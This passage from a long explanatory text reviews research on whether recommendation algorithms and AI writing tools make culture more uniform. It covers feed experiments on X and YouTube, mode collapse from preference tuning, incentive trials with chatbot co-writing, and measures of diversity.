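Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinions moved in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This shift would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Party allegiance and *affective polarization* (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one) did not change.

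Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also found no change in political attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such results are due to whom people follow, rather than to feeds having no influence.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw under each setting. The algorithm raised the share of posts by political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 percent and cut the share by news organizations from 26.7 to 11.3 percent. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept following the accounts it had led them to, so much of that content still appeared in their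 chronological feeds. In terms of cultural evolution, the algorithm had changed their cultural models, and the change persisted after they stopped using the algorithmic feed.

The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation. People had chosen their original feed, and those who preferred the chronological one may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference. The shift in opinion also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and the experiment covered only one platform in one summer. A feed that promoted other content might move opinion in another direction or not at all.

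Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), working independently of X, used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. This did change affective polarization. The result is compatible with the other experiment because X's algorithm changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, while Piccardi's team changed the position of one kind of post.

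### How much users choose for themselves

Many researchers think that users' own choices affect what they watch more than recommendations do. People who watch a lot of partisan videos may be looking for them, and a system that predicts their clicks will then recommend more. Viewing records alone can't separate the effect of users' preferences from the effect of recommendations, because they show only what happened when a particular person used a particular system.

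Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used "counterfactual bots" to try to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from that of users' own choices. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat them alike. The bot then followed recommendations by a fixed rule, and the researchers compared its viewing with what the user had gone on to watch. On average, relying only on recommendations led to less partisan viewing than users' own choices did, especially for people who watched a lot of partisan material.

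This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not pulling the typical viewer towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about how viewers acquired their tastes, because each bot started with a history that earlier recommendations may have helped to create. The X experiment found that kind of influence. Following an account looks like a free choice in the data, even if the algorithm introduced the user to it.

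The effects of recommendations last longer for some choices than for others. Holtz and colleagues found that podcast listeners soon returned to their old habits without the personalized row. X users, however, kept following the activists they had found. The reason may be that an account's posts keep appearing once a user follows it, while a podcast listener has to press play each time. If so, recommendations should matter most where a single click brings someone a stream of later content.

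### Creators who write for the ranking

Brinkmann and colleagues describe a feedback loop between ranking and the creators who adapt to it, which can produce clickbait. Experiments on individual users miss most of this effect. When a researcher moves one person to a chronological feed, the posts in it still come from people who write for the algorithmic one. If headlines have become angrier because angry headlines rank well, both groups in the experiment read angrier headlines, and comparing them shows no difference. Measuring the full effect would require changing the ranking for a whole community, including its creators, and comparing it with similar communities.

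Ranking can also affect who keeps creating. X's "who to follow" suggestions disproportionately helped users who were already the most popular, according to research that Brinkmann and colleagues cite. Lee and Hosanagar warn makers of niche products that they can't rely on recommenders for customers and have to keep finding some themselves. Those who can't afford to may stop producing, and their variants then disappear from the market.

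### Ranking for variety or agreement

Platforms can choose other goals. The simplest change is to give popular items less weight, which amounts to lowering *g*. Fleder and Hosanagar's results suggest that a mild version may not be enough. Sales still became slightly more concentrated when the shop's recommender gave popular products less weight, and products with few past sales still had little chance of appearing. To help them, a platform has to show some items before it has evidence that people like them.

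More variety need not reduce a company's sales. In the same simulations, when recommendations made customers aware of products without making the products more tempting, giving popular items less weight increased total sales and helped customers find products closer to their tastes. But recommenders that aim only for immediate engagement can reduce variety, as the Spotify podcast experiment showed for individual listeners.

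Other designs rank content by agreement across groups, an approach often called *bridging*. Suppose two political camps are the same size. One post pleases 90 percent of the first camp and 10 percent of the second, and another pleases 45 percent of each. The first post ranks higher by total approval, 50 percent to 45, but the second ranks higher if each post is scored by its approval in whichever camp likes it less, 45 percent to 10. Brinkmann and colleagues discuss systems that would steer people towards content that increases mutual understanding, or suggest connections between people that reduce polarization.

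Rewarding agreement can reduce variety, however. A recipe that matters a great deal to only one small community scores badly under a bridging rule, as it does under popularity ranking. A platform that applied such a rule to everything could reduce hostility but make its culture more uniform, so the rule suits political argument better than cooking or music.

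## How people select among AI outputs

People also select among what AI systems produce. Raters choose between a model's answers during training, and users decide which of its sentences to keep. Readers and buyers decide which models to use and whether they want machine-made work at all. Any of these choices can make culture more uniform or more varied.

### Rating answers in training

Language models often give a narrower range of answers after preference tuning than before it, a change that researchers call *mode collapse*. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the raters' tastes. Their argument starts from a standard result. Developers use the ratings to estimate a reward for each possible answer, then adjust the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. A number β sets how heavily they penalize such movement.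 The ideal solution is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". This has the form of one round of selection. The original probability is the answer's share of the population, exp(reward / β) is its fitness, and dividing by the average fitness makes the new shares add up to 1.

Suppose a model recommends a plain tomato sauce in 10 percent of its answers and carrot in the rest, and the reward for the plain sauce is one point higher. With β at 1, the plain sauce has 2.7 times the fitness of carrot, and its share rises to 23 percent. With β at 0.5, it has 7.4 times the fitness, and its share rises to 45 percent. In both cases the answers become more varied, because the raters favour something rare. With β at 0.2, however, selection is so strong that the plain sauce's share rises to 94 percent, and the answers end up less varied than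 at the start. If the raters favour what is already common, selection of any strength makes the answers less varied.

Zhang and colleagues think they do, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. The team therefore splits the reward into two parts:

reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)

The number α measures the raters' *typicality bias*. Putting this reward into the first formula gives

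new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If several answers are equally good, only the power distinguishes them. This is the recipe site's popularity rule with *g* above 1, so common answers become more common at the expense of rare ones. Quality can outweigh typicality when one answer is clearly right. But with jokes or stories, many answers may be about equally good, and the more typical ones are then favored.

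*Verbalized Sampling* tested for a bias toward typical answers using 6,874 pairs from a public collection of rated answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had the same score for correctness, yet raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 when typicality was measured with one untuned model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

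However, equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A well-organized answer may be both more typical and more useful, so α may partly reflect real merit. The team also measured typicality per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The estimates are therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how much it narrows any particular model's output.

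More accurate training would not remove the bias toward typical answers, because a program that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would also predict their preference for such answers. Collecting more ratings does not help either, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). But the same paper found that training a model to imitate example answers does not always make its answers less varied. Some models gave answers that were more varied than the examples, and training could bring models closer to the right level of variety whether their answers were too varied or not varied enough.

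### Asking for more than one answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, *verbalized sampling*, that requires no new training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A tuned model tends to give the most typical response to a request, which for a single joke is the most typical joke. When the request is for five jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, closer to the range the model learned before tuning.

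The table shows average diversity scores across several models, on a scale from 0 (all the texts are alike) to 100 (maximum diversity).

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Much of the gain in variety comes just from asking for several answers, especially with jokes. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, a plain request for all the answers. Both results suggest that tuning hides much of a model's variety without destroying it.

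But users have to ask for it, and someone who gets five jokes will probably tell only one. If everybody picks the most familiar of the five, the variety disappears again. Developers can instead change what training selects. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that do this, including one that keeps good but rare answers in the training data and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. These methods give rare variants an advantage, which is the opposite of conformity.

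### Paying writers to be original

People rarely have to use a chatbot's answer as it stands. How much they change it may depend on what they gain by doing so, and participants in an experiment often gain nothing. Jo and Raghavan therefore varied the reward in two preregistered trials (*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 2026). In the first, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera.

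In each trial, a random half of the participants had access to a chatbot, GPT-5 mini, and had to use it at least once. Half of each group could earn a bonus for originality and the other half for quality. The originality groups imagined a contest with thousands of entries, in which only the most original would win a bonus. The quality groups followed a grading rubric, and everyone who met the standard earned the bonus.

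Jo and Raghavan then calculated how similar each text was to the others in its group. They used seven *embedding models*, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. In 19 of 28 comparisons, texts written with AI were significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone. The comparisons covered the seven models, both kinds of bonus and both trials.

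Among the AI users, the originality bonus made pitches significantly more varied on six of the seven measures. Stories also became more varied on most measures, but none of these changes was significant, perhaps because each group had only 50 people. Even with the bonus, AI users produced less varied work than people writing alone.

Most AI users asked the chatbot for at least one complete draft (91 percent in the story trial and 83 percent in the pitch trial). These drafts were very alike, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. On average, the first drafts were 43 percent more similar to one another than the finished texts, so people restored much of the variety after the chatbot answered.

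### Less copying or better prompts?

An originality bonus could work by making people write better prompts or keep less of what the chatbot wrote. To find out, Jo and Raghavan measured how much of each finished text came word for word from the chatbot. They looked for matching runs of ten words in stories and three in pitches, excluding any run the participant had first typed into a prompt. In the median pitch, 87 percent of the runs came from the chatbot when the bonus was for quality, and 67 percent when it was for originality. Copying also fell in the story trial.

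Editing fits the results better than prompting does. Story writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50 percent more time on their prompts, but the variety of their stories didn't increase to match. Pitch writers with the same bonus made little extra effort, yet their pitches became clearly more varied. The timing also points to editing, since the stories in the two bonus groups began to diverge about 12 minutes into the session, when many people had moved on from requesting drafts to revising them.

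In the story trial, the AI users who copied least wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. They still used the chatbot, sending it almost three prompts on average. But nobody assigned them to copy less, and they may have been more inventive to begin with. The trials show that the bonus increased variety, at least for pitches, but only suggest that reduced copying was the reason. The measure of copying also can't distinguish a writer who deleted the chatbot's sentence, which is selection, from one who reworded it, which is transformation.

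A language model that graded the texts for technical quality gave somewhat lower scores to those written for the originality bonus. But among pitches with the same quality score, from 5 to 8 out of 8, those written for originality were still more varied, so worse writing does not fully explain the extra variety.

People with more experience of AI tended to copy more of its text, so familiarity with chatbots may not make people's writing more distinctive. The two bonuses had different goals, and only the originality bonus made people compete for scarce prizes. Jo and Raghavan see this competition as a rough imitation of real markets, where writers lose out if they resemble their rivals.

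### Competition between producers

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models such a market. Suppose two food writers each use AI to produce one sauce recipe. Of 5,000 readers, 3,000 want a sauce with carrot and 2,000 want one with sugar. If both writers publish the same sauce, they split its readers. A writer without a rival would always choose carrot. But if both writers choose it, each gets 1,500 readers, and either could get 2,000 by switching to sugar.

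Let *p* be the probability that the rival publishes carrot. A writer can then expect

- 3,000 × (1 − *p*/2) readers for carrot
- 2,000 × (1 − (1 − *p*)/2) readers for sugar.

These are equal when *p* is 0.8. If both writers choose carrot 80 percent of the time, neither can gain by changing, so this is the equilibrium. Competition has brought back the sugar sauce, but less often than would be best for readers. On average, 3,600 readers find the sauce they want when writers choose carrot 80 percent of the time, compared with 3,800 at 60 percent. Writers publish carrot too often because some of the readers they gain come from their rival, who would have served those readers anyway.

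Raghavan proves that this pattern holds throughout the model. Having more competitors or a heavier penalty for similarity increases variety, but never beyond the level that is best for society.

Competition can also change which AI model is worth using. Raghavan tested six small language models on Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for example, a fish beginning with S, and gain by giving an answer that nobody else gives. With a single player, Llama 3.1 was the best choice, giving a valid answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for Phi 3.5. With more players, Phi 3.5 did better because it could produce many different valid answers. Making Llama 3.1's answers more random added variety, but much of it consisted of wrong answers. For every pair of models, both kept some users once there were enough players.

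These players were simulated, and they always chose the model and the level of randomness that gave the highest payoff. Real users also care about other things. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's early success to its accessibility and helpfulness, and interest in Meta's LLaMA to its small size, which made it cheap to run. A model that gives unusual answers has no advantage if its users don't know that their rivals are all getting the same answers as each other.

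Some producers also have no reason to be different. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. It doesn't matter to them if another school sets the same problems, unless somebody publishes the solutions.

Even people who lose by being similar may accept the loss. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, model the cost of using the same AI model as other people as

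cost = *v* × (1 − e^(−*X*Δ))

Here *v* is the value of standing out, *X* is the number of other people using the model, and Δ is how much more alike the model's outputs are than people's unaided work. If Δ is 0.02 and 100 others use the model, a user loses 86 percent of *v*. The loss can never exceed *v*, so if AI saves someone more than that, using it is still rational however many others use it too. This may well be true of routine product descriptions, where AI saves a lot of time and few buyers care about originality. Azad and Baten also found that developers can reduce Δ, for instance by having a model write as people with different personalities.

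### Does it matter who made it?

Readers may also prefer human work because a human made it. In social learning terms, this is a context-based strategy because it depends on the source rather than the work itself. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested this preference in 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, in which about 27,000 people read creative writing produced with ChatGPT. Learning that AI was involved lowered their ratings of identical text by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced this penalty, including describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration. Their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, attributes it to readers' sense that such writing is less authentic.

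A 6 percent penalty is small compared with the difference in cost between writing a story and generating one. Ratings are also an imperfect guide to what people buy. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72.9 percent of participants were willing to pay more for human-made work. But evidence of effort, such as a video of the process, also improved their opinion of AI-generated work, so sellers may be able to reduce that preference by providing such evidence.

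The preference may be weaker when people want help with a task. *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports an experiment in which people came up with ideas after seeing examples, some from AI. Labelling the AI examples had no overall effect, but people were more likely to knowingly adopt AI ideas when the task was difficult.

### When nobody labels the work

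Outside experiments, people often have to guess whether a human or an AI made something. In late 2024, a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median participant was right 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

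Participants also named a favourite picture, which they judged to be human-made 76.6 percent of the time. Other participants judged the same pictures human-made 54.6 percent of the time. The gap was similar for AI-generated and human-made favourites. People with the most negative opinion of AI art chose an AI-generated favourite 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for those with the most positive opinion. Yet in every opinion group, between a third and about two fifths of people named an AI-generated favourite that they believed a human had made.

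People may have liked a picture more because they thought a human had made it, or they may have assumed that a human had made it because they liked it so much. Participants named their favourite only after judging all the pictures, so either is possible. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. For each additional point on the seven-point rating scale, the share of "human" guesses was 11.5 percentage points higher. This makes it less likely that the order of the questions created the link, though readers could have silently guessed before rating the poems.

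On either explanation, a preference for human work does little to hold back AI work that people like and can't identify. As with "delve", people can avoid only what they recognize. Labels would help, but people penalize work labeled as AI, which gives makers a reason to leave the labels off. The penalty also applies to writers who used AI only for assistance, so a writer who admits to a little help may lose readers to one who generated everything and didn't disclose it.

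Reliable labels could protect variety only indirectly, by helping human writers and artists stay in business, and only if their work is more varied than what the models produce. But a reader who insists on a human author may still want the same kind of story as everyone else.

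## What homogenization means and what experiments find

Whether AI makes culture more alike depends on what one compares: the books of a single novelist, the books of different novelists, the literatures of two countries, or the novels of one decade and the next. Variety can rise in one of these comparisons and fall in another. In the Spotify podcast experiment, for example, each listener's choices became less varied, while listeners came to differ more from one another.

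Texts can also have similar ideas without similar wording, and vice versa. Two stories about a lost dog that finds its way home may have few words in common, and changing only the last sentence can turn a happy story into a sad one.

### Measuring variety

For variants that researchers can count, such as sauce recipes, a common measure is the *Gini-Simpson index*. It is the chance that two random draws from a population turn up different variants:

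*G* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the variants' shares. *G* is 0 if everyone uses the same variant, 0.5 if people are split evenly between two variants and 0.9 if they are split evenly among ten.

Suppose all the cooks in one valley put carrot in their tomato sauce, and all the cooks in another valley of the same size use sugar. *G* is 0 within each valley and 0.5 for the two valleys together. The between-group share, which is the part of the total variety that comes from differences between the valleys, is

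(total − average within the valleys) / total

This comes to (0.5 − 0) / 0.5, or 1. Then a recipe app reaches both valleys, and half the cooks in each switch to the other valley's sauce.

| | Within each valley | Both valleys together | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After the app | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each sauce is as common overall as it was before, so the total variety has not changed. Each valley now has more variety, but the two valleys' cooking is the same. One researcher could correctly report that the app had made cooking more varied, and another that it had made the valleys alike.

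Stories and essays rarely fall into such neat variants, so most of the studies below use embeddings, the lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. The usual way to compare two embeddings, *u* and *v*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Average pairwise similarity* is the mean cosine over all pairs of texts in a set. Three texts with embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which average 0.47. Subtracting this average from 1 gives the average distance, a measure of variety. The Gini-Simpson index is the simplest case of average distance, where any two different variants are a distance of 1 apart.

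Embeddings reflect topic, style and ideas all at once. Different embedding models also produce different similarity scores for the same texts, so 0.8 in one study may not mean the same as 0.8 in another.

### How alike AI models are

If AI models differed enough from each other, people could avoid the narrowness of any one model by using several. *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) tested this with 22 language models and 102 people on three standard creativity tasks: listing unusual uses for objects such as a fork, writing a chain of up to 20 words in which each word suggests the next, and naming ten words as unrelated as possible.

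The researchers kept seven models for the main comparison, one from each family, because closely related models might resemble each other for trivial reasons. The table gives results from an earlier version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025). Originality here means how far an answer's words are in meaning from the prompt or from each other. The last two columns show the average distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers.

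| Task | Originality, people | Originality, models | Distance between people | Distance between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Word chains | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Unrelated words | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but different models' answers resembled each other far more than different people's did. Phrasing may account for some of this. Among one-word uses for objects, the gap in similarity between models and people halved, from 0.28 to 0.14, but remained clear.

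Telling the models to be bold and promising them $200 for the highest score raised the distance between the uses they suggested for objects from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 for people. Making the models' choice of words more random added variety but soon produced gibberish, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. For 79 percent of model-request pairs, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models in the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

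Judging whether a similarity of 0.8 is high requires a baseline. As a guide to the scale, Jiang and colleagues noted that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison. Using answers from 43 of the same models, they picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the apparent agreement came from answering the same question in the same format.

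Some agreement remained. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and had another language model record what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85 percent compared time to a river. Two of these answers picked at random would both use the river metaphor about 72 percent of the time, so the Gini-Simpson index can be no higher than 0.28. They therefore accept that the models concentrate on one metaphor, but they dispute the original description of two clusters, rivers and weavers. They also object to the choice of time as an example, because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

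People might also choose the river, which has been a common metaphor for time since the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Neither team has human responses for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Wenger and Kenett did test people, so their study is better evidence that models are more alike than people, even though it compares fewer models on more artificial tasks. They also checked their online participants against data that other researchers had collected in person, before chatbots were in wide use, and found roughly similar variety.

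Newer models do not seem to be growing apart. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When listing uses for objects, the earliest models from different companies were about 0.50 apart on average, and the latest were less than 0.40 apart. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Both distances fell in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models. But Patel and colleagues took just one answer per request from each model and did not control for length, so changes in format may explain part of the fall.

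Better prompts help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for less obvious metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase, although the embeddings became much more spread out. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that models from different companies still leaned heavily towards digital technology.

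### Stories and essays written with AI

Using similar models does not necessarily make people more similar, since they edit, combine and reject what a chatbot offers. Much of the research on this question starts from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. A third of the writers worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five.

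Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and usefulness ratings by 9.0 percent, with usefulness meaning suitability for the audience and for publication. Writers who had done poorly on the unrelated-words task gained the most, and those who had done well gained little or nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was 0.87 points higher when writers could get one AI idea and 0.72 points higher when they could get five. The scores of the unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, so these increases amount to about 11 and 9 percent of that range. Scores fall within a narrow range because any two stories of this kind have a lot in common. Even the unaided stories averaged 83 points for similarity to AI ideas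 that their writers had never seen.

Writers with access to AI wrote stories about 5 percent closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests they kept part of the starting point it gave them. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

Writers may not notice this homogenization. In the experiment, those with access to AI rated their own stories no differently from those without it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) suggests that people who routinely use AI get better at steering and polishing its text but seldom ask whether someone else would have got the same result. This explanation fits the evidence, but Mikeda did not test it.

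AI also appears to reduce variety in brainstorming. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cites a 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* paper by Lennart Meincke and colleagues that found ChatGPT made people's ideas less diverse.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, examined differences between groups. They recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random subset of each group received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

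The suggestions often read as if the writer were American. Common ones named pizza as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival, although the model adapted once a text mentioned something Indian. About 53 percent of the text in Indian participants' essays came from the AI, compared with 42 percent for Americans. Indian participants also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks, so they were not accepting everything unchanged.

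With AI, essays became more alike within each country, and Indian participants wrote more like Americans. The change was partly in subject matter, such as the foods they chose, and partly in style, as when Indians described their own festivals the way a Western visitor might. Variety fell both within the groups and between them, unlike in the example of the two valleys, where the app left the total variety unchanged.

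This experiment provides less evidence about people who write in Hindi or Tamil, or about Indians who rarely use English-language websites. They may resist American suggestions more because the suggestions fit their lives less well, or they may have more distinctive habits to lose.

### The average effect

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 measured effects from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. They used a statistical model that allows for several effects coming from the same study. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled estimate as *d* = 0.334. This means that AI use raised similarity by about a third of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant effect.

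If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, an average AI-assisted work is more similar to the rest of its group than about 63 percent of unaided works are to theirs. A reader probably wouldn't notice the similarity after two AI-assisted stories, but might after several hundred.

Wenger and Kenett compared models with people and found much larger effects, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that people restore much of the variety that the models lack, as they did in the incentives trials when they edited the chatbot's first drafts.

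De Rooij and Biskjaer found a larger effect in tasks that limited what people could sensibly propose than in open-ended ones, such as listing unusual uses for an object. This may be because a narrow task leaves fewer good alternatives to the AI's first suggestion. The estimate was robust to changes in their analysis, and they found no sign that unpublished null results would explain it. Because the analysis included only 19 studies, a different choice of studies or measures could still change the estimate considerably.

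### Experiments in which AI added variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* reports a result that differs from the average finding. In its experiment, more than 800 volunteers from over 40 countries read example ideas and then suggested creative uses for objects such as a tire or a shoe. Depending on the condition, none, a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT. The rest were ideas from earlier participants in the same condition.

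When many of the examples came from AI, people's ideas differed more from one another, and the differences grew faster over time. The ideas were no more creative, and a few AI examples made no difference. Participants had not asked for the AI's help and were not told to use its ideas, so their experience was closer to scrolling past machine-written posts than to asking a chatbot for a draft.

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, also passed work from one participant to the next. They used three five-by-five grids, one filled by people, one by GPT-4o and one by a mixture of both. Every grid started with the same story, in which a man called John can't find his key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at every position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on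 it.

The AI-only grid began with the most varied stories but lost some variety over time. The mixed grid started at about the same level as the human-only one, gained variety steadily and ended as the most varied. On average across all rounds, the human-only grid was the least varied. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key to the end, while GPT-4o soon dropped them and wrote about dreams and the cosmos.

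In the mixed grid, people's attachment to the story and the AI's departures from it seem to have balanced each other. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) cites this work as the clearest case of a mixed group behaving differently from an average of its parts. But each condition had 625 stories, which is 25 positions times 25 rounds, so each condition had just one grid. In the Music Lab experiment, eight copies of the same market produced different hits, so one grid per condition is not enough to tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

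### Which stage a person performs

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested whether it matters at which stage people take part. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People performed every stage for some stories, GPT-4 Turbo performed every stage for others, and for the rest a person did one job and the AI did everything else. The analysis covered 427 story versions written in response to four prompts.

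Readers rated stories from the AI-only chains as more creative, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.4 for the human-only chains. But the human-only stories were much more varied, with an average distance of 0.53 from other stories on the same prompt, compared with 0.19 for the AI-only stories.

Adding a person to an AI chain had very different effects depending on the job:

| Job done by a person | Average distance between finished stories |
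|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

First drafts were about equally varied whether people had planned or written them. The later AI stages removed 0.04 of that variety from the stories people had planned and 0.08 from those they had drafted, probably because the AI kept most of the planners' events but smoothed out the drafters' prose. Human reviewers had little effect because the AI usually ignored their advice. People who revised worked last, so no later stage could undo their changes.

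Li and colleagues recommend that people do the planning, because stories with human revisers had a lower average creativity rating, 4.5. The evidence for this advice is mixed. Human planning clearly increased variety, but once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, the stories people planned did not differ reliably in creativity from either the AI-only or the human-only stories. With about 24 chains in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of quality.

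The team also had a language model classify each contributor's changes. People more often dropped parts of a story or gave them a new role, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly paraphrased and added detail. Two AI-only chains produced stories in which a researcher came to see a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. Measured variety in the AI-only chains rose slightly during revision, but Li and colleagues think this was mostly new wording for the same plots.

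### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main differences between the experiments with people.

| Study | Task | Did later participants build on earlier work? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi and Hauser | New short stories | No | Embeddings | Less variety with AI |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Short essays and an email | No | Embeddings | Less variety with AI |
| *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* | Uses for objects | Yes | Embeddings | More variety with many AI examples |
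| Shiiku and colleagues | Elaborating on one story | Yes | Words used | Mixed group most varied at the end |
| Li and colleagues | Stories planned from a prompt | Yes | Embeddings | People alone most varied, AI alone least |

The last two studies are the most useful to compare because their results are opposite. Shiiku and colleagues found that people preserved the story while the AI changed it, and Li and colleagues found the reverse. The different starting points may explain this. Shiiku and colleagues gave everyone the same complete story, and people who are given a story about John and his cat tend to continue it. Li and colleagues gave the planners only a prompt, so different people could take it in different directions, while the AI kept choosing similar ones. AI therefore appears to add variety when compared with people who all start from the same story, but to reduce it when compared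 with people who start from their own ideas.

Repetition also changes the baseline, because a group that learns only from itself can lose variety over time even without AI. Suppose ten people each copy an idea from a random member of the previous ten. Any two of them have a one in ten chance of copying the same person, so the expected Gini-Simpson index, a measure of diversity, falls by a tenth each round, and only 35 percent remains after ten rounds. Real participants also invent ideas, which slows the loss. A chatbot's ideas come from outside the group, so they can add variety even if its repertoire is fairly small. An experiment in which each person writes one story alone has no such loss for AI to offset.

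The same process could make separate groups more alike. If a thousand groups take ideas from one chatbot, each may become more varied while the differences between them shrink, as in the two valleys. The experiment with uses for objects measured variety within sets of ideas, so its result is compatible with groups becoming more alike.

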